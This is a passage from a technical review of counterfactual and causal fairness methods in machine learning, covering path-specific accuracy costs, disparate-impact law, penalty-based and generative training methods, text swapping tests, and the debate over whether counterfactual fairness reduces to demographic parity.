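Another way to narrow the requirement is to limit which people it covers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness on Principal Stratum*, compare college admissions with the selection of runners. A college should not treat applicants with a leg disability differently, but a running coach may take the disability into account. They propose principal counterfactual fairness, which requires equal treatment only for people whose protected attribute has no effect on their own outcome. In symbols, the prediction must satisfy Ŷ(0) = Ŷ(1) for everyone with Y(0) = Y(1).

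A "principal stratum" is a group of people who share the same pair of potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1). Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so Li and colleagues derive statistical bounds to assess whether an algorithm meets the criterion. They also propose a post-processing method that changes as few individual decisions as possible.

The rule works well for the runners, whose disability affects the activity itself, but badly when the effect is an injustice. It does not protect the borrowers who defaulted because prejudiced employers had turned them away, since their group membership did change their outcome. Yet these are the people Kusner and colleagues most wanted to protect.

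Principal fairness is a different idea, despite its similar name. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) proposes grouping people by how the decision would affect them, for example whether detention would prevent a new crime, and requiring equal treatment within each group. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) proves that in general nobody can check this criterion, even with unlimited data.

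### How much accuracy each effect costs

Plečko and Bareinboim ask how much accuracy a model loses when it gives up each effect. Let Ŷ^S be the most accurate predictor with the effects in the set S removed. The path-specific excess loss of moving from S to a larger set S′ is the increase in expected loss:

E[L(Ŷ^S′, Y)] − E[L(Ŷ^S, Y)].

For the pay model, with squared error as the loss and only linear predictors allowed, the results are as follows.

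| Requirement | Best predictor | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | A + W | 0 |
| No direct effect | W + 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual fairness | W − A + 1 | 1 |
| No direct effect and no indirect effect | 1 | 2 |

Removing both effects separately loses twice as much accuracy as counterfactual fairness does. The predictor W − A + 1 has an indirect effect of +1, because group 1 is better qualified, and a direct effect of −1, because the formula subtracts a point for belonging to group 1. The two effects cancel, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. If each effect has to be zero, a linear predictor can use neither A nor W, so everybody gets the same prediction. An employer who adopted the cancelling formula would also treat equally qualified people differently because of their group, which the appeals court's question was meant to detect.

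The figure of 0.25 reflects another part of the definition. Plečko and Bareinboim require every effect that the model keeps to be as large in the prediction as in the outcome. Without this rule, the best line from W alone would have a slope of 1.2 and an excess loss of only 0.20. But it would exaggerate the indirect effect, and some of the forbidden direct effect would return through the qualification. (Their own linear example omits intercepts and appears to misstate a cross term, so its formulas give different losses.)

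The accuracy lost by removing an effect also depends on which effects have already been removed. In the pay model, the loss from removing the direct effect is 0.25 if it is removed first and 0.75 if it is removed after the indirect effect. For the indirect effect, the loss is 1.25 if it is removed first and 1.75 if it is removed second. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all possible orders, which gives 0.5 for the direct effect and 1.5 for the indirect effect, adding up to the total loss of 2. They prove that this average is a Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. With direct, indirect and spurious effects, there are six orders and eight predictors to train, and each additional route doubles the number of predictors.

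The causal fairness/utility ratio is the reduction in the gap between the groups' average predictions divided by the average excess loss. In the pay model, the direct and indirect effects each account for one unit of the gap in absolute value, so the ratio is 2 for the direct effect and about 0.67 for the indirect one. Removing the direct effect therefore closes three times as much of the gap for the same loss. The ratio measures progress towards demographic parity of averages, but it does not show whether the model treats particular individuals as it would have treated them in the other group.

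To train the predictors on real data, Plečko and Bareinboim use a neural network and add a penalty to its usual loss. The penalty is a number λ times the sum of the squared differences between each effect in the predictions and its target. The target is zero for a removed effect; for any other effect, it is the value of that effect in the actual outcome. After each round of training, statistical tests on separate data check whether the effects match their targets. A binary search then raises λ if any test fails and lowers it if all of them pass. The procedure is practical, but with a small test sample, the tests may miss an effect that remains.

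### Results for salaries, reoffending and credit

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to three datasets, presenting each as the work of an imaginary team.

The largest example uses 2018 data from the United States Census Bureau to predict the salaries of government employees, with sex as the protected attribute. Age, race and nationality may produce spurious effects. Removing the indirect effect, which runs through family status, education and work, increased error the most. Removing either the direct or the indirect effect narrowed the pay gap substantially, but removing the direct effect closed more of the gap for each unit of accuracy lost. The imaginary team therefore removes only the direct effect.

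The other two examples measure accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above a randomly chosen person without it. The ratios in the table use the rounded figures that Plečko and Bareinboim report.

| Dataset and effect removed | Loss, as a share of AUROC | Reduction in gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, indirect | about 12% | 5% | 0.4 |
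| COMPAS, spurious | 6% | 3% | 0.5 |
| UCI Credit, indirect | 5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

In the COMPAS data, the indirect effect of race runs through juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge, while the spurious effect comes from age and sex. Removing the direct effect reduced accuracy by a negligible amount. The imaginary team removes the direct and spurious effects and keeps the indirect one.

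The UCI Credit dataset contains records of credit card customers, some of whom defaulted. Sex had almost no direct or spurious effect on the predictions, so removing those effects changed little. The indirect effect ran through education, marital status, employment and financial history. The bank in this example decides to keep the indirect effect because it considers these features to reflect customers' spending behaviour.

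Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension from a causal point of view. In their results, the loss of accuracy varies greatly depending on which causal path is removed. Removing the indirect effect, which is usually the one in dispute, reduced accuracy the most in all three datasets.

The COMPAS result differs from that of Nabi and Shpitser, who found a noticeable direct effect of race in the same county's records. The two analyses compare different racial groups, and Nabi and Shpitser's included only prior convictions as an intermediate variable. Any influence through a variable missing from the model counts as direct. A company could therefore shrink a direct effect by recording more intermediate variables, without changing how it treats anyone.

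### Business necessity in American law

American employment law has long separated justified from unjustified disparities. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a report for Courthouse News Service, describes the traditional three-step test:

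1. The worker shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity.
2. The employer shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, the defence known as business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Plečko and Bareinboim see their method as a source of evidence for such arguments. The employer may keep a route in the model if it can justify that route by business necessity, and the excess loss measures how much worse the model would predict without it.

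Federal enforcement has retreated sharply since 2025. That April, an executive order by President Trump directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines unconstitutional. Under the opinion, according to Knappenberger, an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Background checks and aptitude tests are presumed job-related, and any alternative the worker proposes must serve the employer's purpose equally well.

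The Education Department followed in July by dropping its own disparate-impact standard (ABC News, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). It argued that these cases exceed its authority and in effect force companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). On 8 October, Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the EEOC had voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

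Title VII remains in force despite these steps, so workers can still sue, and the courts will decide how much of the Justice Department's reading to accept. If they accept all of it, almost any causal path through a plausible job requirement would become lawful. An employer could also cite a fairer model's excess loss, however small, as proof that the model is not an equally effective alternative.

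### Who decides which routes are fair?

The obvious objection to path-specific fairness is that someone has to decide which routes are fair, and that person may be wrong or have a stake in the answer. Nabi and Shpitser treated prior convictions as a fair route from race to predicted reoffending. Anyone who thinks police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely will reject that assumption, and with it the claim that the constrained model is fair. Even the Berkeley case is open to dispute, and *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* works out the correction for when the influence of sex on department choice is unfair too.

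The number of judgements can also grow quickly. With three intermediate variables that each influence the later ones and the outcome, there are eight routes from A to Y. Kilbertus and colleagues consider judging each route tedious, which is one reason they label variables instead.

Defenders of the approach accept that choosing which effects to remove is an ethical decision. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) says that the choice depends on ethical standards, the field of application and what the variables mean. Defenders can add that full counterfactual fairness requires such choices too, because somebody still has to decide which attributes to protect, as Silva accepts. Removing every effect also means judging that no route is legitimate, which is probably wrong for the construction firm's strength test.

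This reply shows that every method involves value judgements, but some methods are easier to abuse than others. Outsiders can easily check a lender's single decision to protect race and remove all its effects, whereas a lender that sorts routes makes many decisions and can keep some accuracy each time it calls a route fair. In the UCI Credit example, the bank found that the indirect effect was the only one whose removal would lose much accuracy, and then decided, after talking to a regulatory consultant, that the route was justified. The decision may have been right, but it would be easier to trust if the bank had made it before seeing the figures, or if a regulator had made it.

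## The case for a tunable compromise between fairness and accuracy

Kusner and colleagues would remove every effect of the protected attribute, while Plečko and Bareinboim would remove only the effects that somebody has judged unfair. Many machine-learning engineers instead treat unfairness as one of several things to minimize, and try to reduce it as far as the model's accuracy allows. They want to know how much a prediction changes when the group changes, and how much accuracy the model would lose if the prediction changed less.

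Kusner and colleagues left room for this approach. They wrote that approximate versions of counterfactual fairness would cope better with mistakes in the causal model, and put them off to later work. One such version, which *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* adopts, sets a tolerance δ and requires for each person that

|Ŷ(a, U) − Ŷ(a′, U)| ≤ δ.

### Prediction loss plus a weighted gap

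The usual way to strike the compromise is to put both costs into a single objective, as Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, do. For m people, training minimises

(1/m) Σ ℓ(Ŷᵢ, Yᵢ) + λ · (1/m) Σ Δ(Ŷᵢ, Ŷᵢ′).

Here ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss, Ŷᵢ and Ŷᵢ′ are the predictions from person i's actual and counterfactual records, and Δ measures the gap between them. The weight λ determines how heavily the gap counts against accuracy. If Δ is the absolute difference, the average gap estimates the total effect. More often Δ is the squared difference or, for yes-or-no predictions, the squared difference between the logits (the logarithms of the odds). On the logit scale, a change from 1 to 2 per cent counts about as much as a change from 50 to 67 per cent.

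The table below shows the effect of the weight in the admissions model, assuming a linear predictor, squared error and a squared gap. Excess risk is a predictor's expected loss minus the expected loss of the best unconstrained predictor.

| Weight λ | Total effect (A is an input) | Excess risk (A is an input) | Total effect (A left out) | Excess risk (A left out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
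| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At weight zero, training ignores fairness and returns the most accurate predictor. If A is an input, a weight of 0.25 halves the total effect and adds an excess risk of 0.06, about a quarter of the 0.25 added by removing the effect entirely. The best argument for a compromise is that the first reductions in unfairness increase the loss much less than the last ones do, because small departures from the most accurate predictor barely change the loss.

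Kher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, warn that a very large fairness weight makes the prediction loss irrelevant. The model can then give everybody the same prediction, which removes the counterfactual gap but is useless. In the admissions model, a very large weight forces this result only if the predictor cannot use A. If it can, it approaches the fair predictor 2(X − A) + 0.5 as the weight grows, which still distinguishes well-prepared students from badly prepared ones.

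The penalty is harder to calculate for an attribute such as age, which has too many values to check one by one. Grari and colleagues draw alternative ages at random during training. They also propose a second network that searches for the ages at which a person's prediction changes most, so that the penalty is applied where the model is least fair.

### Training on counterfactual copies

Another method changes the training data instead of the loss. The analyst adds a counterfactual copy of each record and gives it the same outcome as the original. In the admissions model, if a student's record has X = 1.5, A = 1 and a grade of 2, the copy has X = 0.5, A = 0 and the same grade.

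In the enlarged dataset, equally prepared students have the same average grade in both groups, so the best predictor from X and A is the fair one. If the model can't use A, the least-squares line becomes 1.6X − 0.3, and the copies reduce the total effect only from 1.8 to 1.6.

Both the penalty and the copies depend on counterfactual records, which no dataset contains. Much of the research since 2017 has therefore gone into generating them.

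### Autoencoders and adversaries

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the record from the code. Here the decoder also receives A, so the code only has to contain what A does not explain, and can stand in for the background factors U. To generate a counterfactual, the analyst encodes a person's record, then decodes the same code with a different value of A.

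Grari and colleagues assume a simple causal graph in which A and U are independent and both influence X and Y. An analyst who accepts this graph does not need to know how the features affect one another.

The main danger is that information about A leaks into the code. Suppose that in the admissions model the encoder produces U + 0.5A instead of U. The student with X = 1.5 and A = 1 then gets a code of 1. The decoder learns to rebuild the score as the code plus 0.5A, which reproduces real scores exactly. But when A is changed to 0 for this student, the decoder gives a counterfactual score of 1 instead of the true 0.5. The ordinary predictor 2X − A gives 2 for both the real record and this incorrect counterfactual, so it appears perfectly fair even though its true total effect is 1.

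Researchers have two main defences against leakage. One is a penalty, like the one Chiappa and Gillam used, that pushes the codes of different groups towards the same distribution. It usually relies on the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. The other is an adversary, a second network trained to predict A from the code while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

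Grari and colleagues compared distribution matching with an adversary on the Adult income data, using an encoder that took the features and the outcome as input but not A. They measured leakage with a correlation that is zero only if A and the code are independent. It was 0.61 with neither method, 0.61 with one form of distribution matching and 0.18 with an adversary, so the adversary removed much of the leakage but not all of it.

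They also invented a car insurance dataset of 5,000 customers, for whom they knew the true counterfactuals. The protected attribute was age, and the background factors were five traits such as aggressiveness and inattention. Training against copies from a plain autoencoder reduced the true gap only from 0.181 to 0.133. With the adversary, the true gap fell from 0.184 to 0.0014, while accuracy fell from 99.5 to 93.2 per cent. The method therefore works well when the world matches the assumed graph, as it did here. But the gap measured on the method's own copies was 0.0001, which understated the true gap by a factor of 14.

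Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, argue that making the whole code independent of A removes too much information. Some background factors are correlated with A but not caused by it, and these should stay the same in a counterfactual. Their method, DCEVAE, therefore uses two codes. The code for features that A influences must be independent of A, while the code for the remaining features may be correlated with it. If a woman attended a women's school, her counterfactual as a man has a different school but the same year of birth.

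DCEVAE only requires the analyst to sort the features into those that A influences and those that it does not, rather than specify a full causal graph. Kim and colleagues prove that the method gives the right counterfactual effects if it recovers the joint distribution of the observed variables and both codes. Nobody can check that condition directly, because the true background factors are unobserved.

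Two related methods differ in how much causal knowledge the analyst must supply. *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) builds causal constraints from expert knowledge into the autoencoder and proves that the resulting representation can be used to train counterfactually fair predictors. CLAIRE, the method in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, combines generated copies with either distribution matching or an adversary, and does not require a causal graph.

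### Neural causal models

A neural causal model is a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks. The analyst supplies the causal graph, which determines the inputs of each network. Kher and colleagues use one network to generate X from A and U, and another to draw plausible values of U given a person's record. They do not have to assume, as Zhou and colleagues do, that X and A together determine U.

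They train the networks to meet three conditions:

- The features that the model generates for a group have the same distribution as the group's real features.
- Features, group and background factors have the same joint distribution whether the model generates the features from U or infers U from real features.
- If the model moves everybody into group a′, their features have the same distribution as the real features of people in group a′.

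These conditions still do not determine any individual's counterfactual. In the admissions model, the correct counterfactual score for a coached student is X − 1. A model that returns 1 − X would reverse the ranking of the coached students, yet it could meet all three conditions because the normal distribution is symmetric. Kher and colleagues therefore offer an optional penalty on counterfactuals that are far from the real record. Here the penalty would favour the correct counterfactuals, which move each coached student's score by 1 point, over the wrong ones, which move it by about 1.8 points on average. But because the penalty only favours small changes, it could favour the wrong counterfactual where belonging to another group would have changed a person's life a great deal.

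Kher and colleagues also object that earlier penalties compare only average predictions. Two normal distributions with a mean of 0 but variances of 1 and 2 would incur no penalty, even though counterfactual fairness requires the distributions to match. The penalty Kher and colleagues propose compares whole distributions and is zero only if they are identical. Their objection applies to any penalty that averages predictions before comparing them, but not to one that squares the gap between each pair of predictions, as in Grari and colleagues' objective, because that penalty is zero only if every pair matches.

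### Adding a cause of the protected attribute

EXOC, the method in *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables*, changes the assumed causal graph. It adds an unobserved auxiliary variable, S′, to the estimate of knowledge that Fair K uses. S′ influences both the protected attribute A and the outcome Y, and it replaces the direct arrow from A to Y. A predictor may use S′ and still count as counterfactually fair because S′ is a cause of A, not a descendant.

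A control variable, S″, makes the compromise adjustable. The model infers S″ from the outcome, and training adds γ times the squared distance between S′ and S″ to the loss. On synthetic law school data, raising γ from 1 to 2 made predictions fairer but less accurate.

Users of EXOC have to accept that something causes both a person's race and the outcome. The paper gives the example of geography, from which one can work out a population's racial make-up. This brings back the problem of the mother's race, particularly because the model infers S′ partly from A itself.

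The mathematical support is also limited. The paper derives a tighter bound on unfairness than Fair K's only for linear equations and normal distributions. The derivation leaves out the 0.3 per cent of cases beyond three standard deviations and assumes that the direct effect of A outweighs random variation. For other models, the paper offers only an expectation of improvement.

### Fairness as a logical rule

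Logic Tensor Networks are a way of training neural networks to satisfy statements in formal logic. Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, write D(x) for a favourable prediction and state three rules:

- For everyone whose recorded outcome is favourable, D(x) is true.
- For everyone else, D(x) is false.
- For everyone and each of their counterfactual copies x′, D(x) is true if and only if D(x′) is true.

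Each rule has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training maximizes the combined degree. The weights on the rules therefore serve the same purpose as λ. The method accepts counterfactual copies from any generator. Heilmann and colleagues use one that requires a partial causal graph, and the quality of the result depends on it.

In this system, a logical rule is no stricter than a penalty. The degree of truth of "for everyone" is the average over people, so a few badly treated people hardly affect it. "If and only if" can also score unequal predictions higher than equal ones. Suppose it means that each prediction implies the other, and that the system scores this with its formulas for "implies" and "and". Two equal predictions of 0.5 then score 0.56, while unequal predictions of 0.9 and 0.7 score 0.68. Training can therefore raise the score by making predictions more confident without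 making them more equal.

But the rules are easier to read and adapt than a penalty. Heilmann and colleagues found that the general rule made predictions on the Adult data much fairer for white men, the largest subgroup, but less fair for women in the "other" ethnic category. Separate rules for each combination of sex and race mostly prevented this loss of fairness. A lender that offers a loan only to teachers could likewise require fairness among teachers. After training, a rejected applicant can ask whether a similar person in the same subgroup received a different decision.

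### Swapping identity words in text

A counterfactual copy of a text seems easy to make, because one can replace a word that refers to one group with a word that refers to another. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) was an early study of this idea, using a model that rated online comments for toxicity. The model gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 per cent chance.

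They trained models on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tried three remedies:

- **Blindness** replaces every identity word with the same marker.
- **Augmentation** adds copies of the comments with the identity words swapped and the original label.
- **Logit pairing** adds λ times the absolute difference between the logits of a comment and its swapped copy to the loss. It is the gap penalty applied to text.

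The table gives the average change in the predicted probability of toxicity after a swap, for short non-toxic comments from another forum. The last column gives the average difference between identity groups in the share of toxic comments that the model catches.

| Model | Change, words used in training | Change, unseen words | Difference in toxic comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 |
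| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 |

Logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for the 35 words in its training list, but it did little for words outside the list. Overall accuracy barely changed, with every model's AUROC between 0.962 and 0.964. However, larger pairing weights widened the difference between groups in how many toxic comments the model caught.

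Equal predictions are not always right, either, because swapping an identity word can change whether a comment is toxic. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues looked at 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had caught and the strongest version of logit pairing missed. One author judged that 27 of them deserved a different label after the swap. Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments did not solve the problem, because the model learned to treat the identity words as near-synonyms and its predictions for toxic comments hardly changed after a swap either.

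A list of single words also fails to cover much of what people write. For example, changing the religion in "Christians go to church" requires changing both "Christians" and "church". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) notes that earlier methods had been shown to work on short texts or texts with one identity word, and proposes changing several words at once.

Even a perfect swap is not a full causal counterfactual, because it changes only how a text refers to a group and leaves the attribute's other effects in place. If a woman's biography mentions a women's college and a career break, changing "she" to "he" gives a man with the same college and career break. In the admissions model, the equivalent test would change A and leave the score X unchanged. The predictor that ignores A would pass this test, although it had the largest total effect of the three.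 Garg and colleagues accept that their criterion is narrower. Its advantage is that anyone can see exactly what has changed, without imagining a person of another race.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, show that swapping gender words can fail to reveal differences in how accurately a model classifies women and men. They used nearly 400,000 online biographies to train models that predict a person's occupation. In a simple word-counting model, they set the weight of every listed gender word to zero, so swapping those words had no effect for any of the 28 occupations. Yet for most occupations, the share of people the model classified correctly still differed between women and men, because other words in the biographies also reflect gender.

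The same study found that reducing one kind of bias often leaves the other in place. Training on gender-swapped copies almost eliminated the effect of a swap on occupation predictions, but it did not significantly reduce the difference between real women and men. A test on toxic comments with BERT, a small language model by present standards, gave these results in percentage points:

| Training method | Rate of "toxic" predictions, comments about women minus comments about men | Average change when a swap turns men into women |
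|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.8 | +0.9 |
| Swapped copies | −3.0 | +0.3 |
| Undersampling | −1.5 | +1.7 |
| Undersampling and swapped copies | −1.9 | +0.1 |

Undersampling removes training examples from over-represented groups. It narrowed the difference between the sexes on real comments but increased the effect of swapping words, while training on swapped copies did the reverse. The ordinary model favoured one sex by the first measure and the other sex by the second. Combining the methods improved both measures, and on the biographies it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Somebody who tests a text model only by swapping words could therefore approve one that still treats real women and men differently.

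### What can an approximate method guarantee?

Critics can object that a small measured gap guarantees very little. The penalty limits only the average gap over the training data, so the gap may still be large for some people or for new applicants. The penalty also measures the gap on generated copies, which may be wrong.

Results can change greatly depending on which generator makes the copies. Grari and colleagues tested their method on Adult with their own copies and found almost no gap. Heilmann and colleagues tested the same method with copies from another generator and measured a gap of 0.216, larger than the 0.160 for their own model trained only for accuracy. They acknowledge that such comparisons favour methods trained on the same kind of copies used in the test. They also had to repair the published code for DCEVAE and could not reproduce its original results.

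Defenders reply that exact methods need a causal model that nobody has. Zhou and colleagues assume that the background factors are independent of A and can be inferred from X and A without loss. Heilmann and colleagues consider it infeasible to obtain the complete causal model in real applications. If the model is wrong, a proof of exact fairness does not ensure that an applicant is treated fairly, so aiming for a small gap may be more realistic than claiming to have removed it.

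The reply is right about exact methods, but approximate methods still have the problem. They also use a causal model to generate the copies, and a larger penalty weight cannot correct that model's errors. In the leaking code example, the predictor 2X − A already has a measured gap of zero, so even a very large penalty would leave its true total effect at 1.

There is also no technical way to choose the right weight. The EXOC paper uses γ = 1.2 because that value gave a good balance in its tests, but this would not satisfy an applicant who asks why the remaining unfairness is acceptable. The same weight can also allow different amounts of unfairness. With λ = 1 in the admissions model, switching the group changes a student's predicted grade by 0.2 points if the predictor can use A, and by 1 point if it cannot. A regulator would do better to limit the gap between the two predictions directly,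 and would also have to specify which causal model to measure it with.

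## The case that demographic parity does the same work

A regulator could avoid choosing a causal model by requiring demographic parity instead of counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are nearly equivalent. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats their result as established and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason.

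### The two theorems

Both theorems assume that the background factors U are independent of the protected attribute A. Rosenblatt and Witter consider this essential, because U is meant to contain the fair grounds for a decision, and those should not depend on race or sex.

The first theorem is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The proof has three steps.

1. For each record in group a, counterfactual fairness gives the actual prediction Ŷ(a, U) and the counterfactual prediction Ŷ(a′, U) the same distribution. Averaging over all the records in group a preserves this equality.
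2. Since U has the same distribution in both groups, the predictions that group a would get if moved to a′ have the same distribution as those that group a′ actually gets.
3. The actual predictions of the two groups therefore have the same distribution, which is demographic parity.

In the admissions model, the fair predictor 2(X − A) + 0.5 equals 2U + 0.5, which has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 4 in both groups. The most accurate predictor, 2X − A, equals 2U + A, so its mean is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. Because it fails parity, the theorem implies that it can't be counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter recommend parity as a simple test for counterfactual fairness.

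The second theorem goes the other way. Anyone with a predictor Ŷ′(X, A) that satisfies parity can turn it into a counterfactually fair one by declaring its output to be the person's background factor:

u = Ŷ′(x, a).

The new predictor outputs u. Demographic parity makes u independent of A, as the assumption requires, and changing A while holding u fixed does not change the prediction. But everyone gets the same prediction as before, and only the causal model behind it has changed.

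### Six predictors of law school grades

Rosenblatt and Witter also tested whether the causal methods justify the extra effort in practice. They divided the law school data into four groups by race and sex and applied two simple methods that adjust the full model's predictions. Listing 1 rescales the predictions so that every group has the mean and spread of the whole population. Listing 2 uses ranks, so a student at the 70th percentile of her own group gets the prediction at the 70th percentile of all students.

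The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing group differences at least this large if every group's predictions had the same distribution. A very small p-value is strong evidence against parity, but a large one does not prove that parity holds.

| Predictor | RMSE | p-value for parity |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Unaware model | 0.933 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Level 2 (latent variable) | 0.936 | 0.951 |
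| Level 3 (residuals) | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Listing 1 | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Listing 2 | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Both listings were more accurate than Level 2 and took far less computing. Level 3 was more accurate still but failed the parity test, so the listings are better than Level 3 only if that failure counts against it. Silva replies that the failure is a sign that the model's equations are wrong, because the residuals in a correct Level 3 model would be independent of race and sex, and these were not. He also objects to using the unaware model as "Level 1", since the 2017 paper allows only non-descendants of A at that level.

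The admissions model shows why the listings can work. Listing 1 turns the best predictor, 2X − A, into 2.06U + 0.5. This depends only on U, so it is exactly counterfactually fair, and an analyst could calculate it without drawing a causal graph.

### A test with two coins

Demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Let group A and background factor U be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the record contain a feature X equal to U. The prediction is 1 exactly when X and A differ. It therefore equals U in group 0 and 1 − U in group 1, so half of each group gets a 1 and parity holds. Yet switching A reverses every prediction, as in the extreme case from Loftus and colleagues, so the total effect is 1. Counterfactual fairness requires parity at every level of the background factors, as Generali Lince and colleagues showed for their setting, and here parity fails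 among people with the same U.

Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would define a new background factor, V, that is 1 when X and A differ, and the predictor would then count as fair. This assumes a different world, in which V is fixed and switching a person's group reverses X. The two worlds produce identical data. In both groups, X is equally likely to take either value, and this would remain true even if an experimenter could assign people to groups at random.

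| Predictor | Parity | If A does not affect X | If switching A reverses X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 when X = 1 | Holds | Fair | Every prediction reverses |
| 1 when X and A differ | Holds | Every prediction reverses | Fair |

An analyst who checks only parity would approve both predictors, although in each world one of them is as unfair as possible. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) contains a similar counterexample. The features have the same distribution in both groups, so every predictor satisfies parity, but a person with feature x would have had 1 − x in the other group.

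Rosenblatt and Witter use the same rule in one of their proofs, with height as A and charm as U, and count it as counterfactually fair. In their example, a person's charm is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and cannot be inferred from the record. The prediction has an even chance of being 1 whether the person is short or tall, so the rule satisfies the distributional definition. It would fail the stricter definition that Kusner and colleagues considered, which requires identical predictions. In the coin example, U can be inferred from X, so the rule fails both definitions.

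### Silva's reply

Silva says the error in the second theorem is reification, or treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. Nothing connects the invented factor u to what determines a person's features, so holding u fixed does not show how that person would have fared in another group.

His own counterexample uses test scores that are normally distributed in each group. The predictor subtracts the group's mean from a student's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every group's predictions then have mean 0 and variance 1, so parity holds. Whether the predictor is fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the score a student would get in group 0 and the score the same student would get in group 1. Consider a student whose standardised score is 1.5:

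- If ρ = 1, the student would also get 1.5 in the other group, and the predictor is counterfactually fair.
- If ρ = 0.5, the student would get 0.75 on average, and the total effect over all students is about 0.8.
- If ρ = 0, the student's score says nothing about the counterfactual one, and the total effect is about 1.13.

No data can reveal ρ, and the admissions model assumes it is 1. Silva concludes that parity leads to counterfactual fairness only for someone who has already made strong causal assumptions, and he doubts that using parity then saves much work.

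Even those assumptions are not enough if the predictor can take any form. In the admissions model, an analyst could predict 0.5 + 2U for group 0 and 0.5 − 2U for group 1. The distributions match, but the best-prepared students in group 1 get the lowest predictions. Rosenblatt and Witter would exclude this predictor with a further rule that a fair method should preserve the order of people within each group. Both listings satisfy this rule. With a single test score, the listings are counterfactually fair if everybody would hold the same rank in either group, which is again the assumption that ρ is 1.

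They argue for preserving order because people can understand and trust it. They plotted the predictions for 40 Black men and found that the three causal methods ranked the men very differently from the full model and from one another. Silva finds this unsurprising, since each method uses different information and the data predict grades only weakly. When he repeated the exercise with students' real grades, the full model's ranking was little like the true one. There seems to be little reason for a fair predictor to preserve a ranking that was mostly wrong.

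### When counterfactual fairness does imply parity

The first theorem holds under its assumption, and Silva accepts it for the simplest causal graph. Kusner and colleagues had already published a version of it in an appendix. Their version requires that A and X together determine the background factors the predictor uses, and that any observed variables the predictor uses are independent of A given those factors.

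Parity can fail when the record does not determine U exactly. Suppose the test in the admissions model is less reliable for group 1, whose scores contain extra random error with variance 1. The best estimate of U is X for a student in group 0 but only (X − 1)/2 for a student in group 1. These estimates have a variance of 1 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, so a school that predicts grades from them will give group 1 a narrower range of predictions. This problem does not arise in Rosenblatt and Witter's proof because it treats U as a random draw, whereas FairLearning reports an average.

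A counterfactually fair predictor can also violate parity if it uses something correlated with A but not caused by it, as a predictor based on age alone does in the pay example. Silva adds that the path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness, which allow some effects of A to remain, have no simple connection with parity either.

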